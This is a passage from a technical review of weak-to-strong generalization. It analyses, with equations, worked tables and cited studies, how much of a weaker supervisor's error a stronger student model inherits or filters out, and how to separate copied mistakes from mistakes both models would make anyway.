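In the first row, two-thirds of the error is variation, yet the student learns to give the wrong answer to the trap every time and ends up less accurate than its supervisor. In the second, the models' errors are still clearly correlated, but the student avoids them all. What the student learns depends on whether the wrong answer is more common than the right one on inputs the student can recognise as similar, which neither the correlation nor error-incoherence measures.

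Errors can also be consistent on each question and still act like noise. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson and Huang (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model trains on majority votes over its own answers. They found that at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from training on that question. Most of the change comes from training on other questions, so wrong labels do damage mainly when they push the model in the same direction across many questions. In the five models they measured, the errors in the votes shared a direction no more than random rewards did. However, the models were learning from themselves, not from a weaker supervisor, and training on correct labels still led to better final results on new questions.

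## The view that noise depends on what the student can represent

On a fourth view, how much of a supervisor's error is noise depends on the student, because one student may learn as a rule the same errors that another averages away. Much of the mathematical work on weak-to-strong learning supports this view by proving it for simple models. It is much less clear how far the proofs apply to finetuned language models.

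### Inherited and filtered error

Suppose the answers are numbers, and training minimises the squared error. Let $f$ be the function that gives the correct answer to each input, $g$ the supervisor's function and $e = g - f$ its error. For any function $h$, let $\|h\|^2$ be the average of $h(x)^2$ over all inputs, so the supervisor's average squared error is $\|e\|^2$.

The student can represent any weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and nothing else. With unlimited labels, it learns the sum closest to $g$, which is the projection of $g$, written $Pg$. The student cannot fit the remainder, $Qg = g - Pg$.

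The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the student learns $Pf + Pe$. It differs from the correct answer by

$$Pf + Pe - f = Pe - Qf$$

A function that the student can represent is always uncorrelated with a leftover part, so their squares simply add:

$$\text{student's error} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qf\|^2, \qquad \text{supervisor's error} = \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$$

$$\text{gain} = \|Qe\|^2 - \|Qf\|^2$$

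The student inherits $Pe$ and filters out $Qe$. The remaining term, $\|Qf\|^2$, is the error the student would make even with correct labels, and Li and Cai call it $A$. If $A$ is zero, the PGR, measured in squared error, equals the share of the supervisor's error that the student filters out.

A student that treats a group of inputs alike is a simple case, because its projection is the group average. Suppose the correct answer to four inputs is 0 and the supervisor answers 3, 1, −1 and 1, so its average squared error is 3.

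| Inputs that the student treats alike | Student's answers | Inherited error | Filtered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The first two, and the last two | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 3, 1, −1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

The supervisor's answers never change, but the noise-like share of its error falls from two-thirds to zero as the student draws finer distinctions. In general, giving the student extra features can only lower $A$ and raise the inherited error. More features therefore make a student better at learning both the truth and the supervisor's mistakes. The linear probes that Burns and colleagues trained are an extreme case, since the student had all of its supervisor's features and so had nothing to filter out.

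### Misfit and gain

If the student can represent the correct answer, $Qf$ is zero and the gain is $\|Qe\|^2$. This equals the misfit, $\|g - Pg\|^2$, which is the average squared disagreement between the supervisor and the trained student. An experimenter can measure the misfit without correct labels.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general version. They assume only that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available, and that the set contains the correct answer. If $s$ is the function that the student learns and $\langle a, b\rangle$ is the average product of $a$ and $b$, then

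$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\; s-f\rangle$$

The last term cannot be negative. If it were, a small step from $s$ towards $f$ would bring the student closer to $g$. Convexity allows that step, but $s$ is already as close to $g$ as the student can get. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. They suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. A large misfit alone is not enough reason to choose a supervisor. If a supervisor has an error of 10 and a misfit of 6, the student's error is only guaranteed to be at most 4, while with an error of 3 and a misfit of 1 it is guaranteed to be at most 2. Using the rule also requires some correct labels to measure the supervisor's error.

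The guarantee weakens when the student can only approximate the correct answer or has limited data. If its best possible error is $\varepsilon$ and it trains on $n$ labels, the bound gains terms of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $n^{-1/4}$. Making the $n^{-1/4}$ term ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels, so the bound may be of little use for datasets of ordinary size.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including the cross-entropy used in classification. The functions available to real students often don't form a convex set, so the paper also analyses students that average $k$ strong models. The guarantee then has an extra error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

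### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

The identities above explain Li and Cai's example in which supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6. The supervisors' error has a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student can represent only one of them. The student's own unavoidable error, $A$, is 2. Its total error is therefore 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the larger part, which is better than the supervisors' error, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it inherits the larger part, which is worse. For a single supervisor with an error of 5, under the theory, this student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7.

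Li and Cai use a separate example, a pair of situations, to show the limits of unlabelled data. Each input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The supervisor outputs $2u + z + v$, so the student learns $2u + z$. The table gives the errors for two possible truths.

| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
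|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

In both rows, the student drops the $v$ term, which was right in the first and had the wrong sign in the second. The misfit is 1 either way, so it doesn't reveal the gain here. What it lacks is a correction for correct information that the student discards:

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\langle f,\; Qg\rangle$$

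The correction is zero if the student can represent the truth. Otherwise, estimating it takes correct labels, though perhaps not many, because the correction is a single average. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed to tell whether the gain is positive depends on how noisy the labels are and how far the gain is from zero, not on the size of the student's representation.

Li and Cai also simulated collections of supervisors to see how well a supervisor's accuracy predicts its value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when they were structured. If errors do become more structured as supervisors get larger, accuracy should become a worse guide to choosing among them, even if the errors harm students no more than before. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave like the simulated ones.

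### Errors from the supervisor's training data

A supervisor that has the right features can still make mistakes because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much of this error, called variance, reaches the student. It gives the example of identifying a car's make, where the supervisor uses the overall design and the student uses the logo. Noise in the supervisor's training data distorts how it classifies designs. Because these distortions have almost nothing to do with logos, they act as random label noise for the student.

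In their model, the supervisor uses $d_w$ independent directions in feature space and the student uses $d_s$, with an overlap of $r$. The supervisor trains on $n$ labels with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the student trains on $N$ labels from the supervisor. If the features are Gaussian, each direction that the supervisor uses adds $V = \sigma^2/(n-d_w-1)$ to its variance, and the totals are exactly

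$$\text{supervisor} = d_w V, \qquad \text{student} = rV + (d_w - r)\,V\,\frac{d_s}{N}$$

The student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the directions they share, however many labels it gets. In the other directions, the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The table shows the share of the supervisor's variance that reaches the student for $d_s = 100$ and $d_w = 200$, the values Dong and colleagues used in their simulations.

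| Shared directions | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 50 | 32.5% | 25.8% | 25% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45% |

All of this error would change if the supervisor were retrained on fresh labels, so it all counts as noise under the retraining test. But the shared part doesn't count as noise under the prediction test, because the student has the features to predict it.

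In experiments on face photographs, coloured digits and film reviews, Dong and colleagues added noise to the original training labels, and PGR rose. This fits the theory, since the added noise makes the supervisor worse in ways that the student can partly undo, so a higher PGR here does not mean a better student. In simulations with little label noise, the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

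The bound from Xu and colleagues doesn't require the student's functions to form a convex set or include the truth. For squared error, their argument, which averages over training runs as well as inputs, comes down to a single line:

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{g}-s)(s-f)\big]$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the average answer of all the supervisors that could have produced the student $s$, so the last term is zero when the student matches that average.

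A student that copies its supervisor exactly also meets this condition. No other supervisor could have produced that student, so $\bar{g}$, $g$ and $s$ are all the same, and the misfit and the gain are both zero. A useful guarantee therefore also needs the misfit to stay above zero. Xu and colleagues prove that it does in one example, a regularised regression with more features than data, once the student is large enough. A larger student helps there, but finer distinctions made the student worse in the four-input example, so model size alone evidently doesn't determine how much of the supervisor's error the student learns.

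For cross-entropy, their analysis favours students that make confident predictions, which agrees with the success of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

### Limited data and regularisation as filters

A student can filter out errors it can represent if it has too few labels to learn them. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student with the same features and the same training rule. Neither stops training early or uses regularisation, which penalises large weights. A student with 1,000 adjustable weights and 300 labels can learn only the part of the supervisor's function that lies in the 300 directions picked out by its examples. The student misses much of the correct signal if it has too few labels and learns the supervisor's noise if it has too many.

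The student beats its supervisor only for an intermediate number of labels. Depending on the noise and how quickly successive features become less important, this range can be a single interval, every number below the number of features, or two separate intervals.

In Dong and colleagues' model, by contrast, extra labels always help because the student has more labels than feature directions. It can already copy everything in those directions, so further labels only average out the rest. Zeinalpour and Najafi find the same when they give the student more random features than its supervisor. The scarcer of labels and features determines how much error the student filters out, and increasing the other only reduces random estimation error. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to work by Busbridge and colleagues on training language models from other models' outputs, in which too many labels eventually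 removed the student's advantage.

Regularisation can also act as the filter. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. In their model, the best penalty for the supervisor is

$$\lambda^* = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and twice as many examples as features, it is 0.5. A supervisor with a smaller penalty has fitted some of the noise in its data, and a student with a suitable penalty of its own can often remove part of it. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above $\lambda^*$, a student trained in the same way never does better. A student can still beat a perfectly tuned supervisor if its penalty suits the task better, for example by leaving useful features less restricted. Moniri and Hassani suggest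 that good pretraining may give a student this kind of advantage.

These results fit the conjecture if weaker supervisors are also worse regularised. An overfitted supervisor makes errors that the student can correct, while a well-tuned one with the same features does not. But regularisation is a training choice, and a large supervisor can also overfit a small dataset.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's as data increases, even when most of the supervisor's error doesn't come from noisy labels. This never happens if the supervisor is optimally tuned. If the supervisor is badly tuned, a student with the right size and penalty can always improve faster when variance dominates the supervisor's error, and can in some settings when bias dominates.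 In some cases, the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the supervisor's doesn't approach zero.

Bias here means the error that would remain if the supervisor's training labels had no noise. This bias includes more than systematic error, because some of it would change with a different draw of features or examples. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the variance share as a measure of how much error a student can filter out.

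A regularised student can benefit even from an error that it represents perfectly. In an example from Li and Cai, the correct answer is 1, and a penalty makes the student predict half of whatever label it is trained on. The student predicts 0.5 when trained on correct labels, and 1 when trained on labels from a supervisor that predicts 2. The supervisor's overestimate offsets the shrinkage from the penalty, so the PGR is above 1.

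### What this implies for larger supervisors

If larger supervisors share more features with the student, their students may inherit more error even though the supervisors make less. Dong and colleagues' formula allows this. Suppose two supervisors each train on 1,000 labels with $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the student then gets unlimited labels from one of them.

| | Smaller supervisor | Larger supervisor |
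|---|---|---|
| Feature directions it uses | 200 | 100 |
| Directions shared with the student | 20 | 60 |
| Supervisor's error | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| Student's error | 0.025 | 0.067 |
| PGR | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The larger supervisor makes less than half as much error as the smaller one, but its student ends up with more than twice as much error as the smaller one's student. If the larger supervisor shared only 20 directions, like the smaller one, PGR would still fall, to 0.8, but its student would have an error of 0.022, slightly lower than that of the smaller supervisor's student. With unlimited labels, the number of shared directions matters most in this model, rather than the fraction they make up of the supervisor's total.

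The smaller number of directions for the larger supervisor is realistic, since earlier work cited by Dong and colleagues found that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer directions for a task. The larger overlap is an assumption, because Dong and colleagues prove what follows from a given overlap but don't prove that overlap grows with the supervisor's strength. Goel and colleagues found that students gain less from supervisors that resemble them, which fits the idea, but they compared models' answers, not their features.

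Dong and colleagues report overlaps for supervisors of different sizes. In the film-review experiment, they finetuned four BERT supervisors and used Electra, a larger language model, as the student. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Supervisor | Parameters | Directions used | Reported overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 4.4 million | 7,000 | 81 | 111 |
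| BERT-Mini | 11.2 million | 8,500 | 39 | 53 |
| BERT-Small | 28.8 million | 8,000 | 26 | 19 |
| BERT-Medium | 41.4 million | 4,000 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

The reported overlap falls sharply as the supervisor grows, the opposite of what the argument needs, but it would fall even if the models' real similarity stayed the same. The method matches samples of parameters from two different models, and these parameters have no natural correspondence. Two unrelated sets of $d_s$ and $d_w$ directions in a space of $D$ dimensions have an expected overlap of $d_s d_w / D$, and the reported figures roughly follow this formula. $D$ was set to 1% of the supervisor's parameter count, so a larger supervisor means a larger $D$ and a smaller expected overlap.

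The image experiments have a similar problem. To compare models with different numbers of features, Dong and colleagues rotated one feature space at random before measuring the overlap. The expected overlap then depends only on the numbers of dimensions. For one supervisor on the face photographs, the overlap expected by chance is 301.1, and the reported overlap is 301.06. None of these figures shows whether larger supervisors share more features with their students.

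The performance results are more informative. On the film reviews, students did relatively better when the reported overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's directions, which in this experiment was true of the larger supervisors. The same trend appeared in Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

The projection theory is also hard to take literally. A large language model can presumably represent almost anything that a tiny one can, including rules about length or word overlap. If so, the student can represent the supervisor's function, and the theory predicts that with unlimited labels there is no gain over any supervisor, small or large. Students do gain, so the relevant limit must be what they readily learn from the data and training they get, not what they could represent in principle. Read that way, the theory doesn't support either side of the conjecture, because a student may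 learn a tiny supervisor's crude rule more easily than a larger supervisor's subtle misconception.

### From linear models to finetuned language models

Most of these proofs assume that each model's features are frozen and that training changes only the weights on them. Li and Cai also assume that the student responds linearly to its labels, which rules out choosing a new penalty or stopping time for each supervisor. All their experiments are synthetic. Xu and colleagues' inequality is more general, but applying it requires the average supervisor $\bar{g}$, which is usually impossible to compute exactly.

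Dong and colleagues argue that finetuning often changes a model so little that it behaves almost like a linear model, with the gradients of its output as features. This makes the analysis relevant to finetuning in principle. But Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains by updating the student's features than by training only a final linear layer. A theory with frozen features therefore leaves out feature updates, which matter in practice.

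Squared error can also overstate how much inherited mistakes affect classification. Suppose a group of inputs has the correct label +1, and the supervisor labels a random 60% of them +1 and the rest −1. A student that gives them all the same output learns the average label, 0.2. Its squared error is 0.64, compared with the supervisor's 1.6, so by this measure it has inherited 40% of the error. But 0.2 is positive, so as a classifier the student gets every input right.

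Moniri and Hassani also analyse a case in which the features do change. They train two-layer neural networks with a single gradient step on their first layers. The correct answer combines an easy part, specific to the task, with a harder part that many tasks share. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student has already learned the hard part in pretraining, and it can learn the easy part from the supervisor's labels without forgetting the hard one. The supervisor's failure on the hard part is entirely systematic, but the student does not inherit it.

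## Whether shared mistakes are copied from the supervisor or would have happened anyway

When a student and its supervisor get the same question wrong, the student may have learned the mistake from the supervisor's labels, or the question may be hard for both models and the student would have got it wrong even with correct labels. The conjecture is only about copied mistakes, but most published figures on agreement between students and supervisors count both kinds together.

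### How often students agree with their supervisors

Burns and colleagues measured how often a student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test questions. With plain finetuning, agreement was high on language tasks, chess puzzles and chatbot comparisons, for models of every size. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which they took as a sign that students imitate some of the supervisor's errors.

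High agreement doesn't show imitation by itself. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a share $e_w$ of two-class questions, the student on a share $e_s$, and both on a share $b$. Then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_w - e_s + 2b$$

This is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, $1-e_w$, whenever $b$ is more than half of $e_s$, that is, whenever the supervisor also makes most of the student's mistakes. Two models could meet that condition because the same questions are hard for both, even if neither was trained on the other's labels.

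Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, although the larger students had more capacity to learn them and were trained to imitate the supervisor. The trend was the same with cross-entropy instead of accuracy. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Earlier work on distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, had found a similar difficulty.

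In the same curves, agreement is highest when student and supervisor are about the same size, and it falls as the gap between them grows. This suggests that a given student tends to agree more with the mistakes of a larger supervisor, as the conjecture predicts.

Both trends have a simpler explanation, though. On a two-class question, a student agrees with the supervisor's mistake whenever the student is also wrong. Larger students are wrong less often, so they would agree with fewer mistakes even if no student copied anything. Models of similar size may also fail on the same questions because they have similar abilities.

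### A disputed estimate: 28 points out of 34

In 2024, LessWrong users argued about these curves in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk. An optimist had cited the OpenAI experiments against Yudkowsky's argument that AI systems will learn the predictable errors of human raters. In the experiments, larger students kept doing better with the same supervisor. A critic replied with a rough estimate, read off the plots, for a supervisor that is right on 60% of questions.

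| | Share of questions | How often the student agrees | Student's errors, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Supervisor wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

The student is wrong on 34% of questions, and the critic attributed 28 of those 34 points to learning the supervisor's errors. If so, copying was already the student's main source of error. The 28 points assume that the student agrees with 70% of the supervisor's mistakes, a middle value from a wide range, because agreement depends heavily on the student's size. At 50%, the student would be wrong on 26% of questions, and the supervisor would share 20 of those 26 points. The optimist replied that this dependence on size is what matters, since larger students increasingly ignore the supervisor's mistakes.

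Another commenter objected that the estimate treats every shared mistake as copied, which would be valid only if the student could otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly. Two models trained on correct labels would also share mistakes, because some questions are harder than others and the models have traits in common. The objection is strongest when student and supervisor are the same size. Agreement is highest in that case, but training the student on correct labels would more or less reproduce the supervisor, so copying explains almost none of the overlap.

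Retraining a supervisor would only roughly reproduce it, because some of its mistakes would change. When Zhou and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa on WiC with different seeds, about 67% of the mistakes in one run recurred in another. WiC is also one of the 22 language tasks in the OpenAI experiments. If a student is no more capable than its supervisor and repeats 70% of the supervisor's mistakes on such a task, it may have copied hardly any of them. A much more capable student should make fewer of those mistakes on its own, so the same 70% would be better evidence of copying.

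The objection also undermines the optimist's answer. Larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, but that doesn't show that they copy less. Suppose a small student repeats 85% of the mistakes after training on weak labels, and would have made 75% of them after training on correct labels. For a large student, the figures are 50% and 20%. The large student repeats fewer mistakes overall, but training on weak labels raised its share by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the small student.

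### Comparing with a student trained on correct labels

To tell whether a student copied its supervisor's mistakes or would have made them anyway, an experimenter needs to know which of those mistakes the same student makes after training on correct labels. Burns and colleagues trained students this way to measure the strong ceiling, but didn't include them in their agreement curves.

With invented figures, suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40% of questions and the student on 20%.

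1. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 8% of questions (0.4 × 0.2).
2. The same student, trained on correct labels, is wrong together with the supervisor on 13%. The extra 5 points come from whatever the models have in common, such as finding the same questions hard.
3. After training on the supervisor's labels, the student shares mistakes on 16%. Only the last 3 points are evidence that the labels passed mistakes on.

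An experimenter who compared 16% with 8% would attribute 8 points to copying instead of 3.

In this example, the student is equally accurate after both kinds of training. In practice, weak labels usually leave it less accurate, and a student that makes more mistakes will share more of them with the supervisor by chance. The last row below, also invented, shows a student that is wrong on 30% of questions after training on weak labels.

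| Student's training | Student's error | Overlap if errors were unrelated | Actual overlap | Correlation | Share of the possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 20% | 8% | 13% | 0.26 | 42% |
| Weak labels, same accuracy | 20% | 8% | 16% | 0.41 | 67% |
| Weak labels, lower accuracy | 30% | 12% | 22% | 0.45 | 56% |

The overlap rises from 13% in the first row to 22% in the last. A student with the original correlation and an error rate of 30% would already have an overlap of about 18%, so about half of the increase comes from the student making more mistakes in general.

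The last column divides the excess overlap by the largest excess that the two error rates allow, a measure that Gorbett and colleagues call normalized correlation. The student in the second row shares its supervisor's errors most strongly by this measure, but the student in the third row does by ordinary correlation. In an experiment with small differences, which student ranks highest could depend on the measure.

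The change in overlap can also understate copying. A 3-point rise could be 6 points of new shared mistakes minus 3 points of old ones that disappeared. A more informative measure uses only the questions that the supervisor gets wrong and the student trained on correct labels gets right. The 28% that Goel and colleagues found on test questions comes from this kind of measure.

Even this doesn't fully isolate copying, because poor labels can keep a student from learning the task. A student that guesses at random on a two-class question will match the supervisor's mistake half the time without copying it. Training the same student on labels with an equal number of random errors would show how much of the overlap comes from poor training alone.

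### What happens with a stronger supervisor

The comparison matters most for claims about supervisor size. In an invented case, a student repeats a larger share of the stronger supervisor's mistakes than of the weaker one's, but copies fewer of them. The student is wrong on 20% of all questions with either supervisor.

| | Weaker supervisor | Stronger supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate | 40% | 25% |
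| Share of its mistakes the student would make if errors were unrelated | 20% | 20% |
| Share the student makes after training on correct labels | 32.5% | 56% |
| Share the student makes after training on weak labels | 40% | 60% |
| Increase due to weak labels | 7.5 points | 4 points |

Agreement alone overstates how easily the student copies the stronger supervisor's errors. The student repeats 60% of them, compared with 40% of the weaker supervisor's, but it would have made most of the mistakes it shares with the stronger supervisor anyway. The student trained on correct labels makes them too, so they are already part of the ceiling and don't lower PGR.

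Most of the evidence that better models make more similar mistakes comes from models that never trained on each other's labels, so it describes the overlap that exists before any copying. If this overlap is larger for stronger supervisors, students should agree with a larger share of their supervisors' mistakes even if they copy the same share or a smaller one. The agreement curves therefore support the conjecture, but only weakly.

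### How much error independent models share

Gorbett and colleagues give some idea of the size of this uncopied overlap, because none of their models learned from another's answers. They tested 15 open models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. Their main measure is false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept as true. If the models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, false agreement must satisfy

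$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; \text{false agreement} \;\le\; \min(p_1,p_2)$$

False agreement between two models is highest when the less accurate one also makes every mistake the more accurate one makes. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it could be anywhere from zero to 5%, compared with 0.5% if the errors were unrelated. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much two models' mistakes overlap.

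The models' stated answers had a false agreement of 30.2%, largely because the models answered "yes" too often. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by matching the number of claims each model accepted to the number accepted by a linear probe on its activations. False agreement was then 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. The correlation between errors was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes. A different kind of probe, based on logistic regression, had errors that were clearly more correlated than those of the answers.

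A correlation of 0.28 would produce an overlap of 13.5% between models with error rates of 40% and 20%, so the 13% in the invented example is realistic. Weak supervisors might differ because they train on a single task, whereas the answers here came from prompted models. Training both probes in a pair on the same examples could also have inflated their correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues trained them on separate halves of the examples, the correlation fell by only 0.043 for the logistic probes and did not fall for the others.

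Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed the number of shared mistakes.

| | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes based on average activations | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

About half of all false agreement was the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, which diversity can't reduce. Differences in size may also explain some of the drop in correlation, since the drop was no longer clear among pairs of similar-sized models. Picking the least correlated pair could also lead to more false agreement. On a set of simple factual statements, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

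Using a supervisor from a different family than the student would therefore probably not remove many of the shared mistakes that the student didn't copy. It might still affect copying, which Gorbett and colleagues didn't test.

They also show how little anyone can learn about shared errors without correct labels. Their method tests each model on a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake, so how often this happens is a lower limit on the rate of false agreement. After the correction for saying "yes" too often, this limit accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement in stated answers, depending on the dataset. But without labels, two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one can't be told apart from two models that are right. The only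 upper limit available without labels is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which was usually far above the actual rate of false agreement.

### How many of the 28 points could be copied

The upper limit on overlap helps with the LessWrong dispute. The critic's student was right on 66% of questions and its supervisor on 60%. If the student would have scored 85% with correct labels, its PGR was 0.24, close to the median of about 0.25 that Burns and colleagues found for their smallest supervisor and largest student.

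A student trained on correct labels that is wrong on 15% of questions can share at most 15 points of error with the supervisor. At least 13 of the 28 points of shared error must therefore come from training on weak labels, however similar the models are. If the correlation between the student's and supervisor's errors were between 0.28 and 0.42, the student trained on correct labels would share about 11 to 13 points, and the weak labels would account for the other 15 to 17. The higher correlation may be the better estimate, because all the OpenAI models shared an architecture and pretraining data.

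By this rough estimate, the weak labels caused more than half of the 28 points but not all of them, so the objection was right that 28 is too high. The calculation combines numbers read off plots with medians over different tasks, so it can't support a more precise conclusion.

Results with the confidence loss support a similar conclusion. It raised PGR to nearly 0.8 for the same pair of model sizes, which in this example would raise the student's accuracy from 66% to about 80% without any ground-truth labels. Many of the student's mistakes were evidently on questions it was able to answer. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss worked mainly by reducing agreement with the supervisor's mistakes. In a few settings, overall agreement fell below the student's accuracy. On two-class tasks, this happens only when the student rejects more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

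### Mistakes that appear during training

Shared difficulty can't easily explain why a student gets worse as training continues, since the test questions stay the same. On the chatbot comparisons, students much larger than their supervisors often started getting worse before they had seen every training example once, so they can't have been memorising examples through repetition.

Burns and colleagues estimated the damage by using correct labels to find the best point to stop training. Compared with training to the end, stopping there raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot comparisons and 15 on the language tasks. For large gaps on the language tasks, PGR was still about 15 points higher than when the weak labels decided the stopping point. In the example above, where supervisor and ceiling are 25 points apart, 15 points of PGR would be slightly less than 4 points of accuracy.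 The late decline therefore explains only part of the 15 to 17 points. The rest must come from errors the student picked up earlier, or from right answers it never learned because the labels were so poor.

One commenter in the LessWrong thread expected that careful early stopping could usually prevent larger students from doing worse than smaller ones, but that the larger students' performance might still level off because they would have to stop sooner.

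The decline doesn't fit the conjecture well. It appeared when the gap between supervisor and student was large, while students with a small gap usually kept improving. For a given student, the gap is largest with the weakest supervisors, whose errors are supposed to be the most like noise. Part of the reason for this pattern may be that copying lowers a student's performance only slightly when the student is close to its supervisor's level, so the same tendency to copy would be harder to see.

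Chess is a harder case for the conjecture. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and rose substantially as supervisors got larger. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no finetuning, so the weak labels must have caused some of their mistakes. Those students could have learned their supervisor's particular bad moves, or just a weaker style of play. Chess is well suited to telling these apart because a position has many wrong moves, so two models that both fail may choose different ones. Burns and colleagues report that students' overall agreement with their supervisors on chess fell as students got larger, but they don't report how often a student repeated its supervisor's wrong move.

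## Whether stronger supervisors are more confident when wrong

Because a student averages soft labels, one confident wrong label can outweigh several less confident right ones. If one wrong label gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 and two right labels give it 0.65 each, the average is 0.45, and the student learns the wrong answer. A third right label at 0.65 would raise the average only to 0.5.

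According to the conjecture, stronger supervisors are confident in a larger share of their mistakes. The evidence is mixed, partly because studies of confidence don't all measure the same thing.

### Average confidence, calibration and confidence on errors

Average confidence is the mean probability that a model assigns to the answers it chooses. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.9. Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by confidence.

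ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also subtracts accuracy from average confidence, which gives a positive number for overconfident models. Overconfidence rose with difficulty on a test with four difficulty levels, but on SciQ, one of the original weak-to-strong tasks, models were consistently underconfident.

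Each of these measures includes correct labels as well as errors. In the invented example below, two perfectly calibrated supervisors each label 1,000 questions. The smaller supervisor gives a confidence of 0.9 on 400 questions and 0.6 on the other 600, while the larger gives 0.98 on 800 and 0.6 on the other 200.

| | Smaller supervisor | Larger supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 90% |
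| Average confidence | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Errors with confidence of 0.9 or more | 40 | 16 |
| Those errors as a share of all errors | 14% | 17% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The larger supervisor is much more confident overall and slightly more confident when it is wrong, but it makes fewer than half as many confident errors. So stronger supervisors can be more confident when wrong even if they are well calibrated and their students are trained on fewer confident errors.

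Good calibration limits the number of confident errors, but those errors can still be concentrated in one kind of example. A calibrated supervisor is wrong on 5% of the labels it gives with 0.95 confidence. If most of those errors involve a negation, a student can still learn the mistake. Measuring calibration over a whole dataset wouldn't reveal this pattern.

### Keeping only the confident labels

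Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. They also trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the supervisor was very inaccurate, for example 60% accurate, but not once its accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. This held for both language tasks and chess puzzles.

One possible explanation, based on the conjecture, is that a very weak supervisor makes most of its mistakes with low confidence, so the filter removes them, while a stronger supervisor makes confident mistakes that pass through it.

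The same pattern could appear if every error were scattered at random, because filtering also throws away most of the data. In the earlier idealised example, a majority vote over 100 labels that are 60% accurate is right for about 97% of groups. A vote over only the ten most confident labels does better if those ten are more than about 81% accurate. When labels are 75% accurate, a vote over all 100 is almost never wrong, so filtering can barely improve the result.

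Real students of 75% accurate supervisors don't reach the ceiling, probably in part because some of the errors left after filtering are systematic. But the filter probably also favours easy questions, which can leave a student weak on hard ones. The filtering result alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

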